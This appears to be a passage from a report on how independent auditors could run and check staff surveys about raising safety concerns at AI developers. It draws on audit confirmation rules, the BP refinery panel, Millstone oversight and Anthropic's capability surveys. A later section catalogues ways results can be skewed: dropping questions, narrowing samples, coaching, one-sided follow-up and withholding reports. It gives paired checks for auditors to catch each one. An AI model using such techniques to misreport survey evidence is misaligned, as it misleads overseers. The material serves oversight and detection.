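The American rule on audit confirmations is the PCAOB's *AS 2310* (2023), which applies to audits of fiscal years ending on or after 15 June 2025. The auditor must choose which items to confirm, send each request directly to the bank or customer, and receive each reply directly. If a reply goes to anyone else, the auditor must ask the sender to send it again, and if it never arrives, the auditor must treat the request as unanswered. The Federal Register notice of the new standard (2023) reports that inspectors kept finding problems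 with confirmations, and cites enforcement cases over failures such as losing control of the process.

An auditor who ran a staff survey on the same principle would not need to compare the company's file with the platform's log, because the company would never have the file.

The comparison with AS 2310 is limited because the standard covers replies from third parties, while employees are insiders who depend on the company for their salaries and often own its shares. Auditors using the standard have to consider whether the person replying has a reason to mislead them. Controlling the survey assures the auditor that the answers in the file are the ones staff gave, but it doesn't make staff more truthful.

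### From bank letters to questionnaires

At the invented company, the auditor would do the following.

1. Settle the invitation list. The company still has to supply names, just as it supplies the list of its bank accounts, but the auditor decides whom to invite and adds the 300 contractors that HR left out.
2. Write the questions, or at least have the final say on them.
3. Send the invitations. Work email runs through the company's servers, so the auditor might also write to home addresses or put up posters with a QR code, which would let people answer on their own phones.
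4. Collect the answers on a system that nobody at the company can log in to.
5. Send the reminders. If HR did this, it would need to know who hadn't answered.
6. Look for other evidence about people who never answer, for example by interviewing staff from the teams with the lowest response.

AS 2310 is also useful for writing the questions. Auditors can send a letter that states the balance and asks the bank to agree, or a blank form that asks the bank to fill in the figure. The PCAOB notes that blank forms may give more reliable evidence, though fewer people may return them because they take more effort. A survey could similarly ask "Which channel would you use to report a severe risk from one of our models?" and leave a space for the answer. An employee who doesn't know can still tick "agree" next to "I know which channels I could use", but would struggle to fill in the space.

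Auditors sometimes send letters that ask for a reply only if the recipient disagrees. These letters can't be enough evidence on their own, because silence might mean that nobody opened them. For the same reason, an empty whistleblowing channel is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

The auditor doesn't have to build any software. AS 2310 allows an intermediary to carry requests and replies, provided the auditor understands its controls against interception and alteration and checks that they work. The auditor must also find out whether the company could override those controls through money, ownership or contract rights, and if so, must not use that intermediary. A Glint account that HR administers would fail this test, since administrators can change the employee records behind the results. The auditor could open a separate account on the same platform, which would probably pass, except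 at Microsoft, which owns Glint.

The audit check that a reply is genuine is harder to apply to an anonymous survey. Under AS 2310, the warning signs of a tampered reply include an unfamiliar return address and a missing signature. An anonymous response has no signature and may have no return address. The auditor therefore has to confirm that people are employees before they answer, without learning which answers are theirs.

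### The BP refinery survey

The best precedent is a survey of oil refinery workers. In March 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured more than 170. The US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, urged BP to commission an independent review of its safety culture. BP set up an eleven-member panel under James Baker, a former Secretary of State. The Baker Panel, formally the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, reported in 2007.

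The Panel studied process safety, meaning the prevention of leaks, fires and explosions, as opposed to slips and falls. It looked at existing safety culture questionnaires, decided that none fitted, and wrote its own with 65 items. It then chose a survey firm, International Survey Research (ISR), to run the survey at all five of BP's US refineries during the same two weeks in May 2006.

ISR sent four people to the Texas City refinery and two to each of the others to explain how the survey protected anonymity and how it differed from earlier surveys by or for BP. They showed a video in which Baker spoke about the Panel's work, as did the head of the Chemical Safety Board and the president of the steelworkers' union. Employees and contractors could answer online or on paper, sometimes in sessions ISR scheduled on site, and 61% of respondents chose paper. The system accepted only one completed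 survey per worker.

The instructions said that neither the Panel nor BP would try to identify anyone, and that no statistics would be reported for groups of fewer than 15 people. ISR compiled and analysed the responses for the Panel, so it presumably held the raw file.

Of 10,298 employees and contractors, 7,451 (72%) took part, compared with about half of staff in the NHS and Irish banking surveys. The table shows the response at each refinery alongside the Panel's conclusions about trust there, which drew on interviews and documents as well as the survey.

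| Refinery | Responses | Response rate | Trust and openness between workers and management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cherry Point | 1,078 of 1,450 | 74% | Very positive |
| Carson | 1,031 of 1,544 | 67% | Generally positive |
| Texas City | 3,467 of 4,553 | 76% | Not established, though safety culture seemed to be improving |
| Whiting | 1,292 of 2,000 | 65% | Not established, though safety culture seemed to be improving |
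| Toledo | 531 of 751 | 71% | Not established |

(The refineries' figures add up to 52 fewer than the total, possibly because some people left their workplace blank.)

Response rates did not track trust. Texas City had the highest rate and one of the worse relationships between workers and managers, perhaps because people there had recently seen colleagues killed. An AI developer shouldn't present a high response rate as a sign that its staff feel safe.

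The Panel also thought that questions about catastrophic accidents deserved a higher pass mark than those in an ordinary workforce survey, where it acknowledged that 60% positive answers might look good. It generally read a result as positive if more than 80% of answers were favourable and fewer than 20% unfavourable. It wanted BP's management to pay particular attention when unfavourable answers passed 25%.

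The invented company's 80% would be exactly on that line. The Panel probably wouldn't have worried much if the 126 people who didn't agree that they were comfortable were all neutral. If they all disagreed, the unfavourable share would be 20%, which the Panel thought deserved more attention from managers.

The Panel treated the survey answers as perceptions rather than facts, since some respondents might have had no first-hand knowledge. Nobody had used the questionnaire before, so the Panel could compare Cherry Point with Toledo but could not tell whether BP was getting better or worse, or how it compared with other oil companies. A company that has asked its own staff the same questions for ten years is better placed to tell whether it is improving.

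The Baker Panel's most important finding was that BP's improving personal injury rates had given it false confidence that its process safety was acceptable too. An AI developer could make the same mistake by relying on a general engagement survey. The Panel avoided this by writing its own survey questions.

Independent assessors don't always run their own survey. When Scott Berger and Associates assessed the safety culture of MRC, a California refinery, the firm began with a survey that MRC had already run internally, then reviewed documents and interviewed staff. This is quicker, but the survey evidence covers only what the company thought to ask.

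### Millstone

BP accepted its panel after a recommendation, but the owner of Millstone, a nuclear power station in Connecticut, was under an order from its regulator. In October 1996 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) told the owner that, before restarting any of the station's reactors, it had to submit a plan for dealing with safety issues that employees raised and for protecting those employees from retaliation. According to the NRC's later summary (1998), the order also required the company to hire an independent third party to oversee the plan.

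The NRC was specific about who could do this job:

- The third party had to be able to audit the company's handling of concerns and discrimination complaints, and to conduct employee surveys.
- Its members could not have had any direct previous involvement with Millstone.
- The NRC had to approve their qualifications and their oversight plan.
- They had to report their findings to the company and to the NRC in parallel.

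The company proposed Little Harbor Consultants, and the NRC approved it. According to a January 1999 NRC briefing, Little Harbor, the company and NRC staff had held about a dozen public meetings near the plant since May 1997 to discuss progress.

The same month, NRC staff recommended lifting the order, in a paper by the agency's executive director, *Closure of Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight* (Travers, 1999). One commissioner who voted in favour wrote that the company had kept up a good environment for raising concerns for seven months with minimal involvement from Little Harbor (NRC vote record, 1999). The test was whether the improvement lasted once the outsiders stepped back, which a single good survey couldn't have shown.

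The commissioner also supported the company's plan to keep Little Harbor on as a consultant. This was sensible for the plant, which had another reactor to restart, but it weakens the precedent a little, because a firm that hopes for consulting work after its oversight ends has a reason to be lenient during it.

The features most worth copying at an AI developer are the regulator's approval of the firm and the parallel reporting. Millstone's owner could propose a firm but couldn't simply pick a lenient one, and it had no chance to soften the findings before the NRC read them. Both features depended on the NRC's power to keep the reactors shut, and nobody has comparable power under the voluntary White House accord.

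Some regulators run staff surveys themselves. Australia's prudential regulator has surveyed staff at banks and insurers about risk culture, and the NRC's inspector general surveys the agency's employees about its safety culture. A regulator that supervises many firms can ask all of them the same questions, which makes the results comparable across firms, unlike the Baker Panel's.

### Staff evidence in proposals for AI audits

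Researchers who design audits for AI developers have thought much more about interviews than about surveys. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes how an outsider could check whether a company follows its own safety framework. It uses the same four tiers of information as Gomez and colleagues, from organisation charts up to model weights, and lists 24 sources. The list includes staff interviews and casual conversations between reviewers and employees, both with a "medium" confidentiality rating, but not a staff survey.

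Homewood and colleagues also discuss anonymous surveys or reporting systems as one remedy for self-censorship. They think employees may hold back from reviewers out of fear of retaliation, a belief that nothing will change, or worry about breaching a confidentiality agreement. Employees may also share in a collective reward, such as a rising company valuation, that an awkward disclosure would put at risk. Some may see that a written record of a known danger could count against the company in court. But the company would set up these surveys or reporting systems, so the answers could still end up with management.

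Homewood and colleagues also suggest three levels of ambition for a review. The least ambitious uses only structural sources, such as board minutes and interviews with senior executives, so it would include nothing from ordinary engineers. The middle level adds procedural documents and staff interviews.

Homewood and colleagues compare six types of reviewer: the Big Four accounting firms, AI evaluation firms such as METR, consulting firms, AI audit firms, security audit firms and law firms. Accounting firms score high on compliance experience and on handling sensitive information but low on AI expertise, while evaluation firms score high on AI expertise but low on compliance experience. For the two more ambitious reviews, they would pair a Big Four firm with an evaluation firm or other experts.

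None of their five criteria covers survey design, which is a separate skill. The Baker Panel had members with experience of workforce surveys and still brought in ISR. A good team for an AI developer might have an accounting firm in charge, an evaluation firm to check that the questions fit the actual risks, and a survey firm to collect the answers for the auditor.

A more basic problem with relying on compliance reviews is that they check a company against the company's own framework, and Stelling and colleagues found almost nothing about staff surveys in those frameworks. A reviewer who kept strictly to the text might have no reason to ask staff whether they feel able to speak up.

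Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want auditors to look at the whole company, including its safety culture. They define four assurance levels, according to how much confidence an audit should give:

| Level | Typical length | Evidence from staff | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Interviews with key staff about governance | $300,000 to $600,000 |
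| 2, moderate | Months | Interviews across safety, security, policy and product teams | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | Access to all relevant personnel, and a safety culture assessment across functions | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Short-notice interviews, and bounties for whistleblowers | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They doubt that level 3 is feasible yet. Under this plan, the leading developers would get interviews soon and a proper assessment of safety culture possibly in 2027 or later.

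That order makes sense for most of what level 3 involves, such as continuous monitoring of training runs, but a staff survey is much easier to do. It needs no access to models, and an auditor could run one in a few weeks as part of a level 1 audit. The paper's table of access types ranges from board minutes to informal conversations but doesn't include surveys.

Interviews also miss things that a survey might catch. Suppose that 75 of the invented company's 1,500 staff (5%) had a serious concern in the past year and kept quiet about it. An auditor who interviews 20 people at random has about a 36% chance of meeting none of them. Those the auditor does meet have to admit this face to face, possibly with a company lawyer in the room. BP's lawyers attended the Baker Panel's interviews with corporate managers, although the Panel was satisfied that people had been candid.

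An interviewer can find out what is wrong with a monitoring system by asking follow-up questions, which a tick-box survey doesn't allow. The auditor could run the survey first and use it to decide whom to interview. If 40% of the people who test models say they kept a concern to themselves, the auditor should spend most of the interviews on that group.

This is still theoretical at AI developers. Brundage and colleagues knew of no explicit outside assessment of a frontier company's safety and security culture, and they knew of only one staff interview in the pilots that gave evaluators deeper access. No AI developer is publicly known to have given an outside auditor individual staff answers about raising safety concerns. METR's review of Anthropic's survey of 16 employees comes closest, but that survey was about whether a model could do their jobs.

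### A survey without the company's permission

An independent body can also survey employees without the company's involvement. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that works on protections for AI employees, has developed a survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it. It is open to anyone who works at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta. The core part takes about five minutes and an optional extension another ten. AIWI asks what might stop people from speaking up, which channels they could use and how their employers evaluate concerns.

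No employer can edit these questions, remove contractors from the list or see the answers. AIWI recommends using a personal device on a private network. Every question is optional, including the one about where the respondent works.

This freedom makes it hard for AIWI to tell who is answering. AIWI advertises "no metadata collection" on its page, meaning no background data such as times and locations. But in reply to a question about impostors, it says it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey and looks for odd patterns in how they move through it. It also asks about trivial details that only insiders would know, controls how it recruits people, and removes contradictory responses afterwards.

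These checks are reasonable, and AIWI may only mean that it collects nothing that could identify a person. Still, an engineer who reads both statements carefully might decide not to take part. AIWI needs enough information about respondents to exclude pranksters, even though the most nervous respondents want to share none.

The checks are also weaker against insiders, since a loyal employee who wants the company to look good would pass the trivia test. AIWI tries to remove the incentive to flatter an employer by promising not to compare or rank companies. Because of that promise, and because the question about employers is optional, an auditor can't use the survey to learn whether staff at a particular developer are comfortable. The survey also has no response rate, since there is no invitation list.

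AIWI plans to publish a report, but no results appear to be public yet. Once published, the results could show what sorts of barriers exist in the industry and help an auditor write better questions.

With the company's cooperation, the auditor can largely solve the verification problem the way polling stations do. Staff show a badge at the door of a meeting room, the auditor ticks off their names, and each person takes a sealed envelope from a box. The envelope contains a single-use survey code. The auditor then knows that every response came from an employee and that nobody answered twice, but not which code went to whom. However, anyone in the corridor can see who turned up, so the whole company should be invited on the same days. Remote staff would need another method, such as codes sent by post.

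### Cost and security

Brundage and colleagues attach "very high uncertainty" to their cost estimates, but a survey would add little to any of them. If all 1,500 people at the invented company spent 15 minutes on it, that would take 375 hours of staff time, or about nine weeks' work for one person. The auditor would also have to write and test the questions and perhaps visit offices. A developer already paying at least $300,000 for an audit could probably absorb this easily. The burden would be proportionally heavier for small AI companies because, as Homewood and colleagues point out, some of the costs of a review don't shrink with the company.

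Security is a stronger objection, because comments about gaps in a developer's monitoring would be stored on an outside firm's computers. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents involving third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. An auditor that works for several developers would be an especially attractive target.

Like Gomez and colleagues, they recommend secure rooms and monitored access. They also recommend that companies vet reviewers much as they vet new staff. Having an auditor run the survey gives a developer another way to keep technical details out of the comment box. Anyone with a technical concern could explain it to the auditor in person at the company, and the notes could stay there in a locked cabinet that only the auditor can open. However, some people who would have typed a comment won't book a conversation.

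An auditor-run survey also needs only one copy of the answers, held outside the kind of HR systems that Cathedral reached at Anthropic. Some auditors' systems may be no harder to break into, so the developer should check before signing a contract.

### Auditors paid by the company

The company still pays the auditors who run the survey, so in one sense they are no more independent than a vendor. The accord doesn't help much because, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*, it doesn't define who qualifies as independent or explain how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and so has a commercial interest in stricter rules, but the criticism is accurate.

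Homewood and colleagues expect small reviewers to feel more pressure than large ones, because a single client makes up more of their income. Brundage and colleagues describe a further problem for AI evaluation firms, which need companies' goodwill to get access to the next model. An auditor under this pressure could choose milder questions or describe a bad result kindly, without falsifying anything.

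The precedents suggest that company funding doesn't necessarily compromise a survey's independence. BP funded the Baker Panel, and the Panel still found that BP had not provided effective safety leadership. In *Statement from Carolyn W. Merritt, Chairman and CEO, U.S. Chemical Safety Board*, Merritt thanked BP for the money and called the Panel's work thorough, independent and credible. She wasn't a neutral judge, since she had called for the panel and appeared in its survey video. The Panel's finding against BP is better evidence of independence, because a company that could control the findings would be unlikely to allow that one.

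BP could suggest factual corrections to the draft, but the Panel alone decided the final text. The Panel also published its full questionnaire. Its members were prominent people who did not depend on BP for future work, whereas most audit firms will depend on the developers they audit.

For an ordinary audit firm, the protections have to be in the terms of its engagement. Brundage and colleagues propose standard contracts, so that companies can't shop around for a favourable auditor, and a ban on mixing audits with consulting, which would have kept Little Harbor from staying on at Millstone. At their third assurance level, someone other than the company has to fund the audit. They also recommend that auditors write down their questions, measures and criteria for success before they see any results. For a survey, this would mean fixing the pass mark in advance, such as "more than 80% comfortable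 and fewer than 20% not", so that nobody can see a result of 71% and then decide it is encouraging.

It would also help if the auditor sent the full results simultaneously to management and to the independent board committee that the accord requires.

### Getting managers to act

Managers may feel less bound by a survey they didn't design, and can say that the outsiders misunderstood the company. They will also know less if the auditor keeps the raw file, because HR can't look up, for example, which team in London is unhappy.

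The Baker Panel gave BP more survey data than it strictly needed, broken down by refinery and job, but the 15-person minimum for reporting a group's results limited this detail. The Panel mostly did not report separately on three of the nine employee groups most exposed to process hazards, partly because some refineries had too few people in those groups. At an AI developer, a 40-person team that tests models for dangerous capabilities would return about 29 responses at BP's response rate, enough to be reported separately, but a 12-person team never could be, even if its members had serious concerns.

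BP was willing to act on the Panel's findings, agreeing to adopt all of its recommendations and accept an independent monitor for five years, as The Independent reported. Millstone's owner improved enough for the NRC to lift its order. But BP had just had 15 deaths, and Millstone's owner couldn't restart its reactors without satisfying the regulator. An AI developer that gets a bad survey result with no recent accident or regulator's order will feel much less pressure.

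A developer could therefore keep its own survey alongside the auditor's. HR would run short surveys every quarter and use them to fix problems team by team. The auditor would run an independent survey once a year. Its questions would stay the same even if the company changed auditors, so that the results stayed comparable. This would cost more than adding a block of the auditor's questions to the company's survey, but the company would have no access to the answers. Brundage and colleagues suggest that safety culture changes slowly enough to check once or twice a year.

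The audit contract could also require management to respond in writing to each poor result within, say, 60 days, with a copy to the board committee. The following year, the auditor would ask the same staff whether anything had changed.

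## How questions and data can be altered, and how an auditor would notice

A developer that surveys its own staff has little reason to pay for an auditor's survey too, unless the company's results could mislead people in ways an audit would miss. Supporters of company-run surveys expect ordinary audit tests to detect any alteration, while supporters of independent surveys think some of the most effective alterations leave auditors nothing to test. Who is right depends on the alteration, and a company could make at least eight, at stages ranging from writing the questions to deciding whether to publish the results.

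### From 60% to 82% without a false answer

Suppose 300 people at another invented company respond to the statement "I could challenge a decision to release a model". An analyst leaves out the 40 contractors, of whom 8 agree, 10 are neutral and 22 disagree. The analyst then leaves out everyone else who gave a neutral answer.

| Who counts | Agree | Neutral | Disagree | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
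| Everyone who answered | 180 | 60 | 60 | 180 of 300, or 60% |
| Employees only | 172 | 50 | 38 | 172 of 260, or 66% |
| Employees with an opinion | 172 | left out | 38 | 172 of 210, or 82% |

Nobody falsified an answer, and the analyst could defend leaving out both the contractors and the neutral answers. Contractors work for another firm and may have no say in releases, and a neutral answer may come from someone in payroll who has never thought about the subject. But the contractors were by far the least confident group, and some neutral answers may come from engineers who suspect they would lose a promotion if they challenged a release.

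Leaving out the neutral answers adds about 16 points to the favourable share, and leaving out the contractors adds 6. Together, these steps change the result from 60% favourable and 20% unfavourable, which fails the Baker Panel's 80/20 pass mark, to 82% and 18%, which passes.

An auditor who gets only the summary sees 82%. Printing the counts beside the percentage would help a good deal, even without the raw file. If the summary listed 172 of 210 and the survey platform showed 300 responses, the auditor would know that the summary left out 90 of them. Agreement among all 300 would be between 57%, if none of the 90 agreed, and 87%, if all of them did. That range is too wide to rely on, so the auditor would have to ask who the 90 were.

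### Dropping questions and choosing the date

A company can avoid a bad answer by not asking the question or softening it. "I could challenge a release decision" might become "I can share my views on release decisions", which almost anyone could agree with.

The US government changed its own staff survey in public, so the steps are easy to follow. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's central HR agency, began running the Federal Employee Viewpoint Survey in 2002. In early 2025, OPM told agencies in *2025 Federal Employee Viewpoint Survey and Compliance with Recent Executive Orders* (2025) that it would remove 13 questions on diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility, along with questions related to "gender ideology". It would also restore a question on whether managers deal with poor performers, which the Biden administration had removed.

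Each administration had therefore changed the questionnaire to suit what it wanted to know. But dropping a question also ends the record of how answers to it change over time. The 13 questions fed an index that began in 2022, and FEDweek pointed out that the index would end with them.

OPM also postponed the 2025 survey, planned for May, to spare agencies the work while they dealt with the president's priorities. In August it cancelled the survey. FEDmanager's *OPM Cancels Federal Employee Viewpoint Survey for 2025, Retooling for 2026* (2025) quotes an email in which OPM said it wanted to adjust the survey "to align with administration objectives". According to E&E News' *Civil service group launches job survey for feds* (2025), this was the first cancellation since 2002, and it left a gap in the data for a year of layoffs. Many staff were probably unhappy that year, so whatever OPM intended,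 the cancellation meant it had no survey results that might have shown this.

The Department of Veterans Affairs dropped its own staff survey. Its leaders were confident that most of the workforce was happy with the department's direction, according to Navy CRF's *VA cancels plans for employee satisfaction survey this year* (2025). An auditor shouldn't accept such a statement in place of survey results.

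The Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that studies the civil service, ran a survey modelled on the cancelled Federal Employee Viewpoint Survey (FEVS). According to the National Association of Federal Veterinarians' *Amid data gap, an alternative to FEVS emerges for federal employees*, it had 23 questions, compared with 90 core questions in 2024, because its organisers thought the old survey was too long. Some of the 23 were new, so at least 67 of the 90 had no counterpart. An outside body can continue part of a record when the employer stops, but not all of it.

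In June 2026, 23 Democrats in Congress asked when the government's employee survey would return, according to Allwork.Space's *Lawmakers Demand Answers After Trump Administration Cancels Federal Employee Workplace Survey* (2026). The next month, OPM's director, Kupor (2026), told agencies in *Annual Employee Survey Administration Requirements* that OPM would no longer run it. Agencies now run their own surveys, choosing the timing and method, and should include ten core questions that OPM has proposed. Each agency must send those results to OPM and the White House budget office within 90 days.

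This change gives federal agency heads more control over their survey, whereas NHS managers can't choose the questions in theirs. An agency head who expects bad results can now wait for a better month to run the survey. At an AI developer, the timing could matter a lot, since an engineer who objects to a release may be angry the week before it and have forgotten about it by the next quarter.

Managers who can see results as they arrive can also extend a survey that is going badly, send reminders to teams likely to answer favorably, and close it when the results look better. The auditor should ask who could see results before the survey closed.

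### Choosing whom to ask

Narrowing the invitation list, for example by leaving out contractors, can make a company look better. Changes made for good reasons can also affect the result, as they did in Anthropic's surveys of technical staff about its own models. Anthropic uses these surveys to judge whether a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, the point at which its safety policy requires extra precautions.

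For Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic recruited 18 people, mostly from the 30 staff who used its coding tool, Claude Code, the most. They reported an average productivity gain of 220%. For Claude Opus 4.6, a few months later, Anthropic surveyed 16 people and deliberately included staff from general research channels and infrastructure roles. The average gain fell to 152%, although the median stayed at 100%.

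A reader who saw only the two averages might conclude that the newer model helped less, when the main change was in whom Anthropic surveyed. Anthropic explained that heavy users might have work that is unusually easy to automate, but conceded that people with little experience of a model can't judge it well. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues for the opposite approach, surveying staff who have thought hard about the question rather than an unbiased sample.

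A survey about raising concerns should sample as widely as possible, because every employee knows whether they are afraid to raise them. If the company changes who it invites from one survey to the next, it can keep the results comparable by also reporting them for only the kinds of staff it invited both times.

### Coaching

Managers can also influence staff before they answer. This is a known worry in American medicine, where the Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME) surveys residents (doctors in specialist training) about the hospital programmes it accredits. Residents suffer if their programme loses accreditation, so both they and the programme director have a reason to prefer good results.

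*Threats to Reliability and Validity With Resident Wellness Surveying Efforts* compared responses to the same ten wellness items on the ACGME's 2018 survey and an anonymous internal survey across 18 programmes. Scores were higher on the ACGME survey for every item, averaging 4.08, compared with 3.69 on the internal survey. The gap was 1.22 times the typical spread in scores, which is very large for a survey.

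The study lists coaching as one possible cause but didn't measure it. The others it lists are nonresponse, unreliable questions, different ways of collecting the answers and a wish to look good. Nonresponse alone probably can't explain the gap. Only 73% of residents answered the internal survey, against 96% for the ACGME's, but to raise the internal average to 4.08, the 111 who didn't answer would have needed to average about 5.1, which is above the maximum if the scale ran from 1 to 5. So the study is good evidence that residents answered the accreditor more favourably, but only weak evidence that anyone told them to.

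The ACGME holds the data itself and tells residents that no data are linked to individual respondents. This protects residents from reprisals for a particular answer, but it doesn't stop a director from talking to them before the survey. Some of that talk is legitimate. APDIM's *ACGME Survey FAQs* encourages directors of internal medicine programmes to explain the survey's terms and ask for honest answers.

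A manager's explanation of a survey question can become coaching. A manager at an AI developer might tell a team that "severe risk" means only catastrophes that kill thousands. An engineer worried about a gap in a monitoring system might then decide that her concern doesn't count and answer that she has none. The auditor can prevent this by putting definitions and examples in the questionnaire, so that managers don't need to explain the terms.

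### Cleaning the file and going back to respondents

After a survey closes, an analyst has to remove some responses, such as blanks and duplicates, but other exclusions are harder to justify. A rule that excludes inconsistent answers might remove an engineer who knows about the reporting channel but wouldn't be comfortable using it, which is a coherent and important position. A rule that excludes people who finish in under a minute could remove mostly those who ticked "agree" for every question, which would lower the result. The company should therefore choose its rules before it knows whether they will raise or lower the result.

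Another option is to ask respondents what they meant. Anthropic's survey on Opus 4.6 asked whether the model had a better than even chance of becoming a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given improvements to the software around it. Of the 16 respondents, 11 thought this unlikely, three thought it likely and two thought the model could already do the job.

Several of those five had given other answers that seemed to conflict, such as a very low estimate of how much the model helped them. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. Its system card, the document a developer publishes about a new model's abilities and risks, then gave the result as 0 of 16.

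METR objected that Anthropic had followed up only with employees whose answers implied higher risk, and that staff may feel more pressure in a conversation than in a survey. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it had seen only summaries of the exchanges. Zvi Mowshowitz suspected, in the *Claude Opus 4.6* instalment of his AI newsletter, that the five employees had simply been reminded how important it was not to answer yes.

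Following up only with people who gave one answer can distort a result even when every correction is honest. Suppose 5% of people in the 300-person survey ticked the wrong box. Nine of the 180 who agreed meant to disagree, and three of the 60 who disagreed meant to agree. If HR contacts only those who disagreed, three people correct their answers and agreement rises from 60% to 61%. If it contacts everyone, agreement falls to 58%. A fair follow-up would contact everyone, or a random sample, and keep the original answers in the file.

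Anthropic may not have needed to contact anyone. For Opus 4.5, it had decided in advance that it could rule out the threshold if fewer than half the participants thought the model could replace a junior researcher and the median estimate of the productivity boost was below 3×. Under that rule, it could still have ruled out the threshold with five of 16 participants (31%) answering yes and a median gain of 100%, or 2×. But Anthropic set no such rule for Opus 4.6, and Mowshowitz asked how many yes answers would have changed the company's decision.

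For its next survey, on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported in April 2026 that one of 18 participants thought the company already had a drop-in replacement, and that four gave the model a 50% chance of becoming one within three months. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall after "a clarifying dialogue", as they had for Opus 4.6, but this time it didn't hold one. It left the first answers unchanged and told readers not to take them at face value.

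Nobody can go back to staff about their answers to an anonymous survey, because nobody knows whom to contact. The indicator in the EU Code of Practice specifically mentions anonymous surveys, so a developer that did so could hardly cite the result as evidence under that indicator.

### Changing the calculation and the wording of the result

One of the five people Anthropic contacted never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR (2026) criticised the company for counting the missing response as negative. METR's more accurate version was that one participant didn't answer directly and the other fifteen put the chance below 50% after follow-up.

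Also, the lowest available answer was a chance below 50%, so someone who thought there was a 45% chance had to choose the same answer as someone who thought there was almost none. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people write in any percentage. Mowshowitz thought that even a 10% chance should count as reaching the threshold, because the company needed to rule the ability out.

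Nobody outside the company would have known about the wording if METR hadn't received the questions. Staff read in the survey's title and opening line that it would help decide whether the model reached the next safety level, and the table with the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought this could nudge people towards low answers. The question also specified "modest" improvements to the software around the model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) left out the word "modest", which slightly overstated the result. METR expected Anthropic to correct the omission and the miscounted response.

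Redwood Research had a similar complaint about the Mythos Preview survey, in which staff estimated that the model made them roughly four times as productive. Redwood wanted to see the exact question, because "four times" could mean that the tasks staff do today would take four times as long without AI, or that AI helps as much as having everyone work four times as many hours. Redwood guessed that the second figure was about 1.55. It would prefer that a third party survey staff in a standard way across companies.

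Publishing a questionnaire is easy. Anthropic released all the questions from a separate study of how 132 engineers and researchers use its models, under the title *Claude at Work Survey*. The first question asks for the respondent's name. That is harmless in a study of working habits, but in a survey about raising concerns it would probably deter the people the auditor most needs to hear from.

### Withholding the report

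A company that runs several surveys can publish only the most favorable one. Suppose 60% of staff agree with a statement all year, and HR asks 100 randomly chosen people each quarter. In any one quarter, there is about an 18% chance that 65% or more of those asked will agree. The chance of this happening in at least one of the four quarters is about 55%. If the company publishes only that quarter's result, its staff will seem more confident than they are.

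The company may also control what the auditor publishes. When METR reviewed Anthropic's survey evidence, Anthropic could veto publication of the review. It didn't use the veto and redacted nothing, even though METR thought the evidence was inadequate to support the report's conclusion. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on other evidence. It wants future agreements to allow only redactions.

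A company can also go without an external review. Writing about Anthropic's next risk report, Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust that helps govern the company had the power to request an external review but had not done so. By then, he wrote, substantial numbers of engineers thought a model could potentially replace junior staff within several months. Anthropic had also added a test of how many of its own past technical problems a model could diagnose, and the result of such a test doesn't depend on whom the company asks.

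An auditor can find surveys that a company hasn't mentioned by looking through the vendor's invoices or asking the vendor for a list of every survey it ran that year. Asking a few employees which surveys they remember takes even less work.

### Misleading results and ordinary revisions

None of these cases shows anyone falsifying answers. OPM announced its changes and gave reasons. Anthropic's system card reported the first answers (11, 3 and 2) alongside the 0 of 16, and critics could object to the follow-up only because the company had described it. But a reader who stopped at the summary, or read only the later Risk Report, would have learned only that no participant believed the model met the threshold.

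Auditors can rarely prove intent, so they should look at when the company made a change, whether it disclosed it, and whether it applied the same rule to favourable and unfavourable answers. For example, rewording a question in an early draft, with a note that staff found the old wording confusing, looks like ordinary revision, but the same change a week after a bad result is suspicious even if the new wording is clearer.

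Several changes together may be stronger evidence than any single change. The auditor can list every change to the questions, the sample and the calculation, and note which way each one moved the result. If each change were as likely to hurt the company as to help it, six changes would all favour the company by chance about once in 64 times.

An auditor can report, without accusing anyone, that agreement was 60% among all respondents and 82% among employees with an opinion, and let readers draw their own conclusions.

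### Setting up checks before the survey opens

Most of the useful checks depend on something that the company does before it sees any answers.

| Route | Check | Does the check close it? |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping or softening a question | The auditor holds a locked copy of the questionnaire, and the company publishes the wording | Only for questions that existed in an earlier version |
| Choosing the date | The audit contract fixes the opening and closing times | Mostly, though managers can still time bonuses around them |
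| Narrowing the invitation list | A dated log of the list, with counts of employees and contractors | Yes, if the auditor can compare it with a list that HR doesn't keep |
| Coaching | Definitions in the questionnaire, and a question about whether anyone suggested answers | No |
| Excluding responses | A written exclusion rule, and a digital fingerprint of the full file | Yes |
| Going back to respondents | First answers stay in the file, and any follow-up covers everyone or a random sample | Only if the company can't tell who gave which answer |
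| Changing the percentage | A written formula, and counts beside every percentage | Yes |
| Withholding the report | A list of planned surveys, agreed in advance | Only if the auditor also receives the results |

A locked questionnaire can still change if someone finds a mistake in it. The company would send the auditor the new version and explain the change, much as the NHS survey's organisers publish their edits each year.

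The written rule can be short. It might allow the analyst to exclude only blank and duplicate responses, and require the analyst to count neutral answers in every percentage and report results for employees and contractors both separately and together. Under that rule, the only headline figure for the 300-person survey is 60%.

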